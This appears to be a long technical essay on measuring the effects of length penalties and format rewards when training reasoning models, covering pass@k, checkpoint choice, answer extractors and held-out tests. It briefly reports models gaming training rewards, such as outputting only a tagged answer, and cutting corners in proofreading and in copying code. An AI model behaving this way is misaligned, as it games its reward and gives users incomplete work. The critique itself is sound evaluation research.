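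*A Sober Look* reports cases in which pass@1 rose but pass@10 fell. On AMC 2023, DeepScaleR scored 6.1 points above its starting model on pass@1 but 1.7 points below it on pass@10. On AIME 2024, II-Thought scored 2.5 points above its starting model on pass@1 but 3.6 points below it on pass@10. These two results contradict the researchers' conclusion that pass@k falls only when pass@1 also falls. However, they are right that there is no consistent pattern, and each drop in pass@10 amounts to about one question or less.

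Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, used pass@k to test a length penalty. Their method, LC-R1, rewards short correct responses and adds a reward for ending the reasoning once it has reached the correct answer. They sampled 256 responses of up to 32,768 tokens to each AIME 2025 question and plotted pass@k for k from 1 to 128. The curves before and after compression almost overlap. They conclude that compression doesn't harm the model's ability to find a solution through repeated attempts.

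With n responses of which c are correct, the usual estimate of a question's pass@k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With n = 256 and k = 128, a question that the model solved only once counts as half solved. Losing a question that it used to solve regularly would lower the curve by 3.3 points. The overlap is therefore good evidence that LC-R1 didn't lose several of these 30 questions without gaining others.

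The curves alone can't rule out that the model stopped solving one question and started solving another. Cheng and colleagues also plotted the 7B model's accuracy on each question against the number of tokens the original model had used. Accuracy per question stayed similar, and responses shrank by a similar proportion whether the original ones were short or long. The model is therefore unlikely to have swapped many solved questions for others.

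The claim that the method leaves problem-solving unchanged for any specific problem is too strong. Even if the model lost none of the 30 questions, it could have lost up to about 10% of similar questions (the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%). Pass@k at high k also hides large drops in reliability, because a question whose solve rate falls from 50% to 5% still has a pass@128 of 99.9%. And because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, some of the correct answers among 256 responses may be lucky guesses.

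In the main results, with a 16,384-token limit, LC-R1 reduced the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 37.7% to 36.2%, averaged over 64 responses. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so this drop is inconclusive. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.1%. By Wang's rule, even one response per question would give an interval of only about ±1.5 points there. The 3.5-point drop on this easy test is therefore clear evidence of a loss, which the pass@k curves on AIME could not have provided.

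### Choosing the checkpoint

The measured loss also depends on which checkpoint the researchers test, as Laser's dip and recovery showed. *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents unusually detailed training curves. Its method records the shortest correct response so far to each training question. A correct response gets a reward of 1 if it is at most 10% longer than this record, and 0.5 if it is longer than that. A wrong response gets 0.

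Over 300 steps, accuracy on the training batches rose from 68.0% to 76.5% while responses became 69% shorter. But accuracy dipped between about steps 100 and 150, when the length targets tightened fastest, then recovered.

In another run, Bian and colleagues gave long correct responses no reward. By step 100, average length had fallen from about 7,600 tokens to under 500, and accuracy on AMC 2023 from about 55% to below 35%. The final model scored 7.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 27.9% for the starting model. A paper that reported only the best checkpoint of such a run could leave out the collapse.

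Picking the checkpoint with the best test score also raises the reported accuracy when nothing has improved. Bian and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints, one every 10 steps. *A Sober Look* reports that the 1.5B starting model's score on AMC 2023 has a standard deviation of 3.9 points across runs. With that much noise, if all 30 checkpoints were equally good, the best score would be about eight points too high on average with one response per question, and almost three points too high with eight responses.

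Testing the chosen checkpoint again with new responses removes this bias, but not the advantage of having chosen a checkpoint that happens to suit those 40 questions. Bian and colleagues used AMC 2023 both to monitor training and as one of their five mathematics tests, and the 1.5B model's score on it rose from 62.0% to 65.8%. They saved the checkpoints partly for model selection, but they don't give a selection rule in their training details. Any such advantage probably has little effect on their headline result, since the average relative gain is 4.5% with AMC and 4.1% without it.

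The noise on the larger tests is a bigger problem for the claim that accuracy rose. Bian and colleagues tested each model only once on MATH-500, where the 1.5B model went from 81.0% to 82.2%. In the same paper's breakdown by difficulty, the starting model scored 82.2% and the trained one 83.0%. The starting model's two scores differ by as much as the reported gain. By Wang's rule, the interval for that gain is about ±3.4 points, so the result doesn't rule out a loss of two points.

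To avoid overstating a method's results, researchers can fix the number of steps in advance or choose the checkpoint using validation questions that appear in none of the reported tests. They should apply the same rule to the control run, because comparing the best of 30 penalised checkpoints with the last control checkpoint would favour the penalty. They should also publish the whole curve of accuracy and length.

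Another option is to average over neighbouring checkpoints instead of picking one. Wang did this for two training runs tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. In a paired comparison of single checkpoints, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. However, smooth, well-separated curves can still mislead, because every point comes from the same questions and so the curves don't show question noise.

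## Format rewards and the program that reads the answer

Extra samples and a better choice of checkpoint don't correct for a grading program that misses correct answers. If a model solves a problem and ends with "so the train arrives at 5", a program that reads only an answer box marks the response wrong. After training with a format reward, the model may write the 5 in a box, and its score rises although its answer is the same. If the training also includes a length penalty, that rise can hide a loss of accuracy caused by shorter reasoning.

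### How an answer extractor works

An answer extractor finds the final answer in a response so that a program can grade it. Grading a mathematics response usually takes three steps:

1. Search the text in a few set places, such as the last answer box, a pair of answer tags, the words "the answer is" or the last number.
2. Clean up the result by removing dollar signs, spaces and thousands separators.
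3. Compare it with the correct answer, ideally in a way that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.

Programs that extract answers differ most in where they search. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, copied nine extractors from six public code repositories. The one from the MATH benchmark reads only the last box. The multiple-choice extractor in OpenAI's simple-evals looks for a line such as "Answer: B". The Qwen2.5-Math extractor tries several places and can fall back on a letter anywhere in the text. Extractors also differ in what they do when they find nothing. The one from Open-Reasoner-Zero returns the whole response. Because Lyu graded multiple choice on the first character, a returned response that opened with the word "Answer" counted as a choice of option A.

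The same kind of program often computes the reward during training. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the reward is 1 if the boxed answer is correct and 0 otherwise. There is no separate format reward, but a response without a box gets 0. Suppose three of four responses reach the right answer and only two of them box it. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, so the correct response without a box is 0.5 below the mean, the same as the wrong one. A paper that never mentions a format reward can therefore report a gain that comes partly from format.

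### A reported gain of 21.7 points over a real loss of 5

Strict accuracy counts a correct answer only if it is in the required format. Lenient accuracy counts it wherever the response states it. The two are related by

strict accuracy = lenient accuracy × share of the correct answers that are in the required format.

In this invented case, a model learns to use the box while its reasoning gets worse:

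| | Lenient accuracy | Correct answers in the box | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| After training | 65% | 98% | 63.7% |
| Change | −5 points | | +21.7 points |

The format gain is the part of the reported gain that comes from answers becoming readable. Here it is 21.7 − (−5) = 26.7 points. Strict accuracy would have stayed at 42% even if lenient accuracy had dropped to 42.9%, so reporting only strict accuracy could have hidden a loss of 27 points.

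Comparing with a control run cancels most of this format gain only if the control run keeps the format reward. If that control run answers 72% of questions correctly and also boxes 98% of its correct answers, it scores 70.6%, and the penalised model is clearly worse. If a control run with the same 72% accuracy drops both rewards and still boxes only 60% of its correct answers, it scores 43.2%, about 20 points below the penalised model.

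Strict accuracy is the right measure for someone whose software reads only the boxed answer. For that user, the rise from 42% to 63.7% is a real improvement, though a clearer prompt might have achieved much of it without training.

### Strict and lenient accuracy during training

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored responses from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with both a strict and a lenient answer extractor. In training, they rewarded the model for a correct number inside answer tags or a box. The lenient extractor also accepted the last number in the response.

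| | Strict | Lenient | Responses in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| End of the first run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Longer run: first row | 5.0% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| Longer run: after 2,000 further steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

In the first run, strict accuracy rose by 12.5 points and lenient accuracy by 3.3, so about three quarters of the measured gain came from better formatting. The confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 questions, so the lenient gain is about four questions.

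The longer run probably improved the answers too. Lenient accuracy rose by 10.8 points, which is more than the interval of about ±8.5 points that Wang's rule of thumb gives for a test of this size. But the gain may not all come from the last 2,000 steps. Du and colleagues write that they restarted from a checkpoint where progress had levelled off, but they label the first row of the longer run as the base model, and the figures in that row are much closer to the base model's than to those from the end of the first run.

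The format changed first. About 86% of the total strengthening of internal features happened within the first 50 steps, mostly in features for formatting such as paragraph breaks and answer delimiters. When Du and colleagues strengthened these features directly in the untrained model, strict accuracy rose to 19.2%, slightly above the level at the end of the first run. A short training run is therefore especially likely to produce a gain that comes mostly from format.

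They also trained five versions of the model with different data or algorithms. On MATH-500, strict accuracy rose by 4 to 13 points in all five, but lenient accuracy fell by 1 or 2 points in three. Those drops could be noise, but strict accuracy alone would not have shown them.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, found larger format gains on GSM8K. They trained models to write the final answer after four hash signs. Their strict extractor read only an answer in that format, while their lenient one used the last number in the response if it found no such answer.

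| Model | Strict: before → after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.1% → 75.4% | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 10.2% → 41.5% | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 65.6% → 85.4% | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7% → 91.6% | 13.9 | −0.2 |

The 7B Qwen model's answers did not improve, even though its score rose by almost 14 points. A third extractor, Math-Verify, measured a change of 0.0 points, with an interval of about ±1.3.

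Before training, rewording the prompt raised the 1.5B Qwen model's strict accuracy from 11.1% to 54.4%. With the new prompt, training added 20 points of strict accuracy instead of 64. The lenient gain was 3.9 points, almost the same as with the first prompt. The size of the reported strict gain therefore depended mostly on how badly the first prompt had worked.

Chang and colleagues also ran the most direct control for a format reward, in which they stopped rewarding the hash signs but still rewarded correct answers. The 1.5B Qwen model's strict gain fell from 62.7 to 7.3 points, averaged over three training runs, and SmolLM2 went from a gain of 31.2 points to a loss of 0.8. In another experiment, they requested and rewarded a box instead of the hash signs. The Qwen model gained only 6.9 points, because it already tended to box its answers. SmolLM2, which at first used neither format reliably,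 gained about 30 points with either.

A lenient extractor can also make mistakes, so two people read 625 of the responses. They estimated the 1.5B Qwen model's real gain at 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on how one counts unclear answers, which agrees with the lenient score. But the sample was small, with a confidence interval from −27 to +30 points. This is enough evidence to show that the strict gain was much too high, but not that the answers improved.

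On MATH-500, the readers' result resembles the invented case. The 7B model trained on GSM8K with the hash signs gained 8.5 points in strict accuracy, while the readers' estimates were losses of 6.6 to 9.7 points. The interval again includes zero. The responses show one cause of error. In one run, 67 of 500 responses had the correct answer in a box but a wrong one after the hash signs. The model worked out −50 in one of these responses and then reported 50.

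Training on one format can also make a model worse at using another. Before training, the 7B model used the hash signs in 95% of responses when asked to. After training with the box, this share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 in the fifth. An evaluator who relied on the hash signs would have measured a large drop in accuracy in those four runs, even though accuracy under lenient scoring barely depended on the training format.

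*Spurious Rewards* (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for producing a box, regardless of its contents. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, which Lyu describes as about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. The essay on incorrect baselines reports a 16.4-point rise instead, probably from another version of the paper.

The same paper's other results make it doubtful that the 13.8 points are purely a format gain. Random rewards favour no particular format, yet they raised the same model's score even more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about why the Qwen model improved so much. Scoring the responses again with a lenient extractor would show how much of the 13.8 points came from putting answers in the box.

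### The same outputs scored twice

Lyu measured format gains in models that other groups had trained and released, so the method needs no reinforcement learning. It scores stored responses from a starting model and its trained version, first with a public extractor and then with a "fixed" extractor that Lyu wrote.

The fixed extractor applies the same rules to both models. On multiple-choice questions, it accepts a boxed letter, a letter alone on a line, or a letter that follows a set phrase such as "the answer is". If it finds none of these, it marks the response wrong instead of excluding it.

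The main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The trained versions all come from the SimpleRL project, three of them from the release described in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and were rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. Lyu tested the models on up to 500 questions from each of MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, three multiple-choice tests that go well beyond mathematics.

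Lyu pooled 46 comparisons, each of which combines one pair of models, one test, one prompt and one public extractor. To qualify, a comparison needed a clearly positive reported gain, and the fixed extractor had to find an answer in at least half of each model's responses, at similar rates for both. The public extractors reported an average gain of 22.5 points. The fixed extractor found 4.0 points in the same responses, so

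format share = (22.5 − 4.0) / 22.5 = 82%,

with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

Training mainly changed where the models wrote their answers. Across all pairs with matching inputs, a box appeared in 27% of the starting models' readable responses and 58% of the trained models'. The gap was wider, at 35% against 82%, on questions where neither model reached the token limit, so responses cut off before the final box don't explain it. Asking for a box in the prompt reduced the format share only from 86% to 79%.

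Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced the result. To test this, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the correct answers or which model had written them, and a third settled their disagreements. By their readings, the format share was 77%. When the fixed extractor found a letter, they found the same one 98.6% of the time. They also found answers that it missed, and these were more often correct in the trained models' responses. No person has checked the responses, and the sample is too small to show whether the difference between 77% and 82% is more than chance.

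One set of responses shows how much the choice of extractor matters. Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version each answered 500 ARC-Challenge questions, using a prompt that asked for a boxed answer.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero | the last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | a box or a clearly stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | a box first, then the text | +1.0 |
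| simple-evals | a line such as "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

The last result is not a fair test of simple-evals, because its own prompt asks for that line. The disagreement between +9.8 and +1.0 is more interesting. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the starting model's responses but only 7 of the trained model's. In most of the 56, the starting model had written a whole option on its own line, such as a letter followed by a sentence. The language models that read 80 of these questions scored both models at 90%. The real gain was therefore probably small, and even the fixed extractor overstated it.

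### Where the 82% does not apply

The 82% doesn't show how much of any published gain came from format, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied box-reading extractors to tests on which the extractors' own repositories don't use them. Lyu did not reproduce the evaluation by Zeng and colleagues, which used a different prompt and a script, based on Qwen2.5-Math's, that also reads letters in the text.

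Two extractors that read only the boxed answer account for 89% of the total reported gain behind the result. Their format shares are 85% and 83%, compared with 56% for Qwen2.5-Math's extractor. The rule for selecting comparisons matters less, but it probably favours a high format share, because a large format gain helps a comparison qualify. Including every readable comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowers the overall format share to 75%.

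The prompt can matter more than either. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, Lyu asked for a boxed answer in the system message, replacing the model's usual instructions. The format share was 31%, compared with 88% and 86% for the two main prompts. With the pilot's prompt, the starting model gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses, and training mostly taught it to state one. This counts as a real gain under the fixed extractor. The gain is useful to anyone who needs an answer, but it doesn't show that the model knows more.

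The result also did not hold for a larger model. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with the DAPO recipe, the format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Before generating the responses, Lyu had stated that a share below 40% for this pair would limit the main result to models of 7B and below. When asked for a box, the 32B starting model used one in 99% of its responses, so training could hardly increase that rate. Without that request, the trained model rarely used a box either. This pair differs from the others in size, training recipe and laboratory, and one pair isn't enough to determine which of these differences matters.

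The box-only extractors reported almost no format gain on MATH-500 and GSM8K, where both the starting and the trained models boxed about 96% of their readable answers. This is reassuring for papers on length penalties, which mostly test mathematics and often start from models that already box their answers. But Chang and colleagues found large format gains on GSM8K when answers were marked with hash signs, which some of the models rarely used at first. The subject matters less than whether the starting model already writes its answers in the format the extractor reads. A paper that adds a multiple-choice science test to its mathematics tests can therefore show a format gain on the science test alone.

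### Format rewards that change accuracy itself

A format reward can also make the reasoning worse. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with two rewards. The first gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second also gave −1 to any response that broke a format rule, such as a requirement to put the final answer in a box. Both were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and often ignore such rules.

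This invented group of four responses shows why the penalty can do harm. The advantage is again the reward minus the group mean.

| Response | Correctness only: reward | Advantage | With format penalty: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no box | 1 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Right, no box | 1 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, boxed | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Wrong, no box | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |

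With the penalty, the only response that training reinforces is wrong. A model that already uses the box in nearly every response would rarely produce such a group of responses.

With the format penalty, Llama's responses quickly became longer without becoming more accurate, and its training eventually collapsed. Qwen's accuracy fell below that of the run without the penalty later in training, and its responses became much shorter. Qwen had followed the format from the beginning, so unreadable answers are an unlikely cause of the drop. These results come from training curves for two models and one penalty size, so they don't show how large the loss would be with other models or penalty sizes.

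The Qwen result also makes the effect of a length penalty harder to measure, because a format penalty alone shortened the responses and lowered accuracy. If a paper adds both penalties and compares that run only with one that has neither, readers can't tell which penalty saved tokens or lowered accuracy.

A stricter format can also help. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) scaled reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model and compared two format rules on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters. The loose rule required only tags around the reasoning. Under it, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, because the model added endless garbled text after its answer. The strict rule prevented this by requiring tags around both the reasoning and the answer, and requiring the response to stop after the last tag.

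The two studies don't contradict each other, because Zeng and colleagues compared a format penalty with no format rule, whereas Tang and colleagues compared two rules. The strict rule in *Ring-Zero* also solved the specific problem of responses that never stop, which waste tokens whether or not their answers are right. Other parts of the training may have contributed to that problem, such as the loss, which gave longer responses more weight. When Tang and colleagues weighted every response equally in a separate experiment, the length stayed flat. They report no accuracy figures for the two format rules, so that comparison is evidence only about length.

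A strict format can therefore shorten responses. If the comparison model keeps writing after its answer and the trained model doesn't, some of the token saving comes from learning to stop. Du and colleagues saw an extreme case on training questions, where one model's responses shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learned to output only a tagged answer, while its reward stayed high. On held-out questions, it still wrote solutions of normal length, so the saving on the training questions would have been misleading.

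### Three checks on a reported gain

Lyu recommends three checks that require no new training, the simplest of which is to name the extractor. The name alone may not be enough, because how researchers run the extractor also affects the measured gain. On the ARC-Challenge responses, the gain was 1.0 points when Lyu ran Qwen2.5-Math's extractor as its repository does, and 12.8 points without one step that looks for a letter in the text. Researchers should therefore publish the exact code along with the prompt.

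The second check is the extraction rate on the starting model, which is the share of its responses in which the extractor finds an answer. Researchers can measure it before they train anything. As with cut-off responses, each unread one might be right or wrong, so true accuracy lies between

strict accuracy and strict accuracy + (1 − extraction rate),

provided that the extractor reads the answers it finds correctly. If the model in the invented case boxes right and wrong answers equally often, its extraction rate is 60% before training and 98% after. True accuracy was then between 42% and 82% before training and is between 63.7% and 65.7% after it. These ranges show at once that the reported gain of 21.7 points could be a loss.

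Dividing strict accuracy by the extraction rate corrects for missing boxed answers only if the model puts right and wrong answers in the box equally often. Under that assumption, 42/60 gives 70% and 63.7/98 gives 65%. For Du and colleagues' starting model, the division gives 5.0/9.2, or 54%, but lenient accuracy was 27.5%, because the model used the required format much more often when it was right.

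The third check measures the format gain directly by rescoring the stored responses with a more lenient extractor. It should cover the starting model, the control run and the penalised model. An extractor that accepts almost anything can introduce its own errors. One of Lyu's early extractors returned answers for 10% of the starting model's responses and 4% of the trained model's, even though those responses stated none.

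An extractor can also fail by accepting too little. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy measured with Lyu's fixed extractor fell 19 points after training. The extractor found an answer in 80 of the starting model's 100 responses but in only 53 of the trained model's. Of the answers it found, 74% were correct for the starting model and 75% for the trained model. Researchers should therefore report the second extractor's extraction rate for every model and read a sample of the responses in which it finds no answer.

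## Held-out benchmarks and skills outside mathematics

Most of the models in these papers learn to be brief on mathematics problems. A good extractor and a large sample make the mathematics scores more reliable, but those scores don't measure how well a model writes code, gives medical information or answers questions about long documents, which users also want. A model trained to stop after its first answer to an algebra problem may do the same in a subject where its first answer is often wrong. Only held-out benchmarks can show whether it does, and some are much further from the training data than others.

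### Three degrees of held-out test

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a study of supervised training, sorts its tests in a way that also works for length penalties. It treats MATH-500 and AIME as the trained domain, and code, science and general knowledge as reasoning in new domains. A separate group covers general abilities such as following instructions and telling the truth. For a model that learned brevity on mathematics, the division looks like this:

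| Held-out test | Examples | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the trained kind | MATH-500, AIME 2025 | Whether the shorter reasoning works on unfamiliar mathematics problems |
| A new subject | GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench | Whether steps the model could safely skip in mathematics matter elsewhere |
| A new kind of task | Proofreading, long documents, software repair, refusing harmful requests | Whether the model now cuts corners where the task itself takes many tokens |

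New questions of the trained kind are the weakest check. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions, then compared their scores on the test:

gap = (score after training on the test − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test.

With GRPO, training on the test set gave almost the same test accuracy as training on the training set. On MATH, the 7B Qwen2.5 model rose from 68.8% to 74.0% with either set. On GSM8K, it scored 91.7% after training on the training set and 91.9% after training on the test set. Supervised training on worked solutions left a gap of 35% between the two on MATH.

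Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen questions are no longer enough to test generalisation. A more favourable interpretation is that reinforcement learning teaches models methods that work equally well on all problems of the same kind. Under either interpretation, MATH-500 mostly shows how well brief reasoning works on problems like those in training.

They also trained models on 2,000 problems with similar content, then tested them on five sets of 80 problems each, with text increasingly different from the training problems.

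| Change in accuracy | Closest | | | | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |

There are too few problems for either final loss to be convincing by itself, but the gain shrinks steadily in both models. The experiment used no length penalty, so ordinary training for correctness may be enough to cause a loss on questions unlike those in training. Researchers need to rule this out before attributing such a loss to brevity.

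### Seven tests after training on mathematics

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) has one of the broader evaluations of a length penalty. It trains Qwen3-8B on 13,000 mathematics problems, first by fine-tuning the model on its own solutions (either the shortest correct ones or solutions without the closing summary), then by reinforcement learning with a length penalty. The penalty equals the share of a correct response that comes after the first correct answer. The seven tests include CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge, and LongBench v2, which covers documents of 8,000 words or more.

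The table gives the results for the version that learned to omit the summary. The last column compares it with a model trained by reinforcement learning with a 16,000-token cap and no other length penalty.

| Test | Starting accuracy | Change | Tokens saved | Change against the run without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.6% | +0.2 | 50% | −0.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 75.5% | −2.3 | 32% | −3.0 |
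| AIME 2025 | 68.5% | −6.1 | 31% | −4.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.5% | +3.0 | 32% | +2.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.5% | +0.7 | 45% | +0.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.1% | −1.8 | 8% | −1.2 |
| LongBench v2 | 39.7% | −2.1 | 14% | −1.7 |

On average, this version lost 1.2 points and saved 29% of the tokens, while the other version lost 0.9 points and saved 23%. The abstract gives a loss of 1.6 points for this model, which matches neither result. Qwen3-32B lost about 2.7 points and saved about 40% of the tokens.

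Responses to science and everyday knowledge questions became much shorter and accuracy didn't fall, which is evidence that the token savings transfer outside mathematics without harm. The largest loss of accuracy was in mathematics, on AIME 2025. The run without a penalty is an imperfect control because it also skipped the fine-tuning stage, but the loss is nearly as large against that run as against the starting model.

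The results for code and long documents are harder to interpret. Responses to the programming problems became only 8% shorter, so this test can't show whether a large reduction would be harmless. The researchers attribute the small savings on both tests to the mathematical training data.

They also report that simple baselines (fine-tuning on short solutions and reinforcement learning without a length penalty) beat all the other efficiency methods on these two tests. Their evidence is an AUC score like the one in OptimalThinkingBench, but the scores they print can't be right. An average of accuracies below various thresholds can't exceed the accuracy without a threshold, yet the starting model gets 94.3 on LiveCodeBench while solving only 73.1% of the problems.

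The two simple baselines were also more accurate than the two new versions. On LiveCodeBench, both baselines scored 72.5%, compared with 71.3% and 71.7% for the new versions. On LongBench v2, they scored 39.3% and 39.5%, compared with 37.6% and 39.1%. A truncation penalty with a target of 8,000 tokens did even better, keeping the starting model's accuracy on both tests while using 15% fewer tokens on code and 22% fewer on long documents. It beat both new versions on accuracy and length.

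These differences are only a point or two. With one response per question, Wang's rule would give intervals of about ±2.7 points on LiveCodeBench and ±4.3 on LongBench v2. The researchers sampled ten per question, which narrows the intervals, but the advantage of the simple methods is still plausible but not certain.

### A checkpoint that had lost three points on AIME

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, found that brevity spread further. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL on mathematics with a penalty that applied only when all eight responses to a question were correct, and only to responses longer than the median. They then took a checkpoint that had lost three points on AIME and tested it on other benchmarks:

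| Test | Subject | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | −1.7 | −31.7% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | −0.8 | −41.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | −0.4 | −34.8% |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | +1.1 | −33.4% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | +0.9 | −22.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Code | +3.7 | −31.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −1.3 | −22.1% |

Responses became at least 22% shorter on every test, so the shortening clearly transferred. This makes the table better evidence about harm to accuracy than it would be if some lengths had barely changed. Choosing a checkpoint already known to have lost accuracy was also sensible, because it shows what happens on other tasks once the length penalty has started to reduce accuracy.

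The general-knowledge and instruction-following results are consistent with transfer without harm, but the logic-puzzle score fell by 1.3 points, which may be noise. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a measured change of −0.4 points doesn't rule out a loss of several points.

The gain on code may come from more responses finishing within the token limit. Li and colleagues report that about 18% of the programming responses that had previously run over the limit now finished within it. As in the tests at low token limits, finishing more often doesn't show that the model reasons better. Separate results for the responses that had always finished would settle whether it does.

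The table also compares the checkpoint with the starting model, not with a control run. In this experiment, 90% of each training batch was ordinary training to answer correctly. That training might have raised accuracy outside mathematics and offset some of the accuracy lost to shorter responses.

The choice of checkpoint matters a great deal. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues continued compression for longer in four runs, each with a different share of mastered questions in its training batches. Accuracy on AIME eventually collapsed in all four, and the model gave wrong answers with no reasoning. They argue that this behaviour spreads quickly because brevity generalises so well, although they show the collapse only on AIME.

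### Whether brevity caused the loss

A control run is even more important outside mathematics than within it, because reinforcement learning on mathematics can improve some other skills and damage others even without a length penalty. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found both effects on tests ranging from coding to planning.

Arora and Zanette's 1.5B model lost 13.6 points on Logical Deduction. A control run with no penalty lost 6 points, so the penalty accounts for only 7.6 of the 13.6, and even that figure is uncertain because the control's error bar is wide.

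In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they tested their control run on science and code as well. Their fixed penalty per step, which did clear harm on AIME 2024, had little effect on these subjects:

| Test | No length penalty | Fixed penalty per step | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 25.2% | 59% |
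| GPQA Diamond | 35.6% | 35.8% | 52% |
| LiveCodeBench | 18.9% | 18.3% | 51% |

The penalty may have harmed skills outside mathematics without GPQA detecting it. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing alone scores 25%. If the model either knows an answer or guesses, a score of 35.6% means it knows about 14% of the answers. On AIME, the penalty reduced the model's correct answers by 22%. Losing the same share of what it knows on GPQA would lower its score by only about 2.4 points, too little to detect reliably with 198 questions.

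The result for code is more reassuring. A 22% loss would have lowered the score by about four points, but it fell by 0.6. As with the hardest difficulty bins, a model's score can't fall far on a test it could barely do, so papers that train 1.5B models should account for this when choosing science and coding tests.

*SHAPE* (2026) also compares a method that favours concise reasoning with ordinary GRPO. After training on mathematics, its models matched or beat those trained with GRPO on GPQA Diamond. The paper concludes that conciseness does not degrade general knowledge, but the test is too small to support such a strong conclusion.

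### Tasks that need many tokens

A short solution to a math problem can be as good as a long one, but proofreading requires reading every word, so a model that skips words will miss mistakes.

In an informal 2026 experiment, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's penalty at α = 0.4. They then gave the original and trained models a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single spelling mistake, "independant", and asked them to count the errors. The original model was right in 94% of 100 attempts, usually after going through the text word by word, while the trained model was right in 84%. In half of its wrong responses, the trained model had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found nothing.

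The standard error of this difference is

√(0.94 × 0.06/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) = 4.4 points,

so the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 1 to 19 points. That is probably more than chance, though only just. A larger weakness is that all 200 responses concern the same text and the same mistake, so the interval says nothing about other texts. The researchers also compared the trained model with the original one on this task. They had a run with α = 0 and could have used it to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the other training.

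When prompted to work step by step, the trained model went back to checking individual words. The penalty had therefore changed the model's default method, but the model could still use the old one. Users who know about the problem can get around it with a prompt, but most won't know about it.

The researchers had also checked accuracy on AIME 2025 during training and seen no drop, but they used only one response per question. By Wang's rule, the interval would be about ±18 points, so they could have missed a loss much larger than the one in proofreading.

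Another shortcut appeared in a programming task where the model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the complete result. A more heavily penalised version made the change correctly but often stopped before copying the rest of the code. Its performance recovered when the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part also needed a change. The model seems to have dropped the copying and kept the reasoning, but pasting its output over the original file would still delete code.

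Accuracy may fall less on tasks that involve tools. Li and colleagues trained Xiaomi's much larger MiMo-V2-Flash to be brief on mathematics, code and logic problems, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified with thinking mode off. The average number of rounds, in each of which the model acts and sees the result, fell from 110 to 96. The share of software-repair tasks it solved fell from 73.4% to 72.3%.

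Applying the penalty directly to a version trained for software work also cut token use, by 67%, while the score fell from 72.1% to 70.3%. By Wang's rule, the interval for a single attempt at each task is about ±4 points. The token saving is clear, but the loss of accuracy could be anything from zero to nearly six points.

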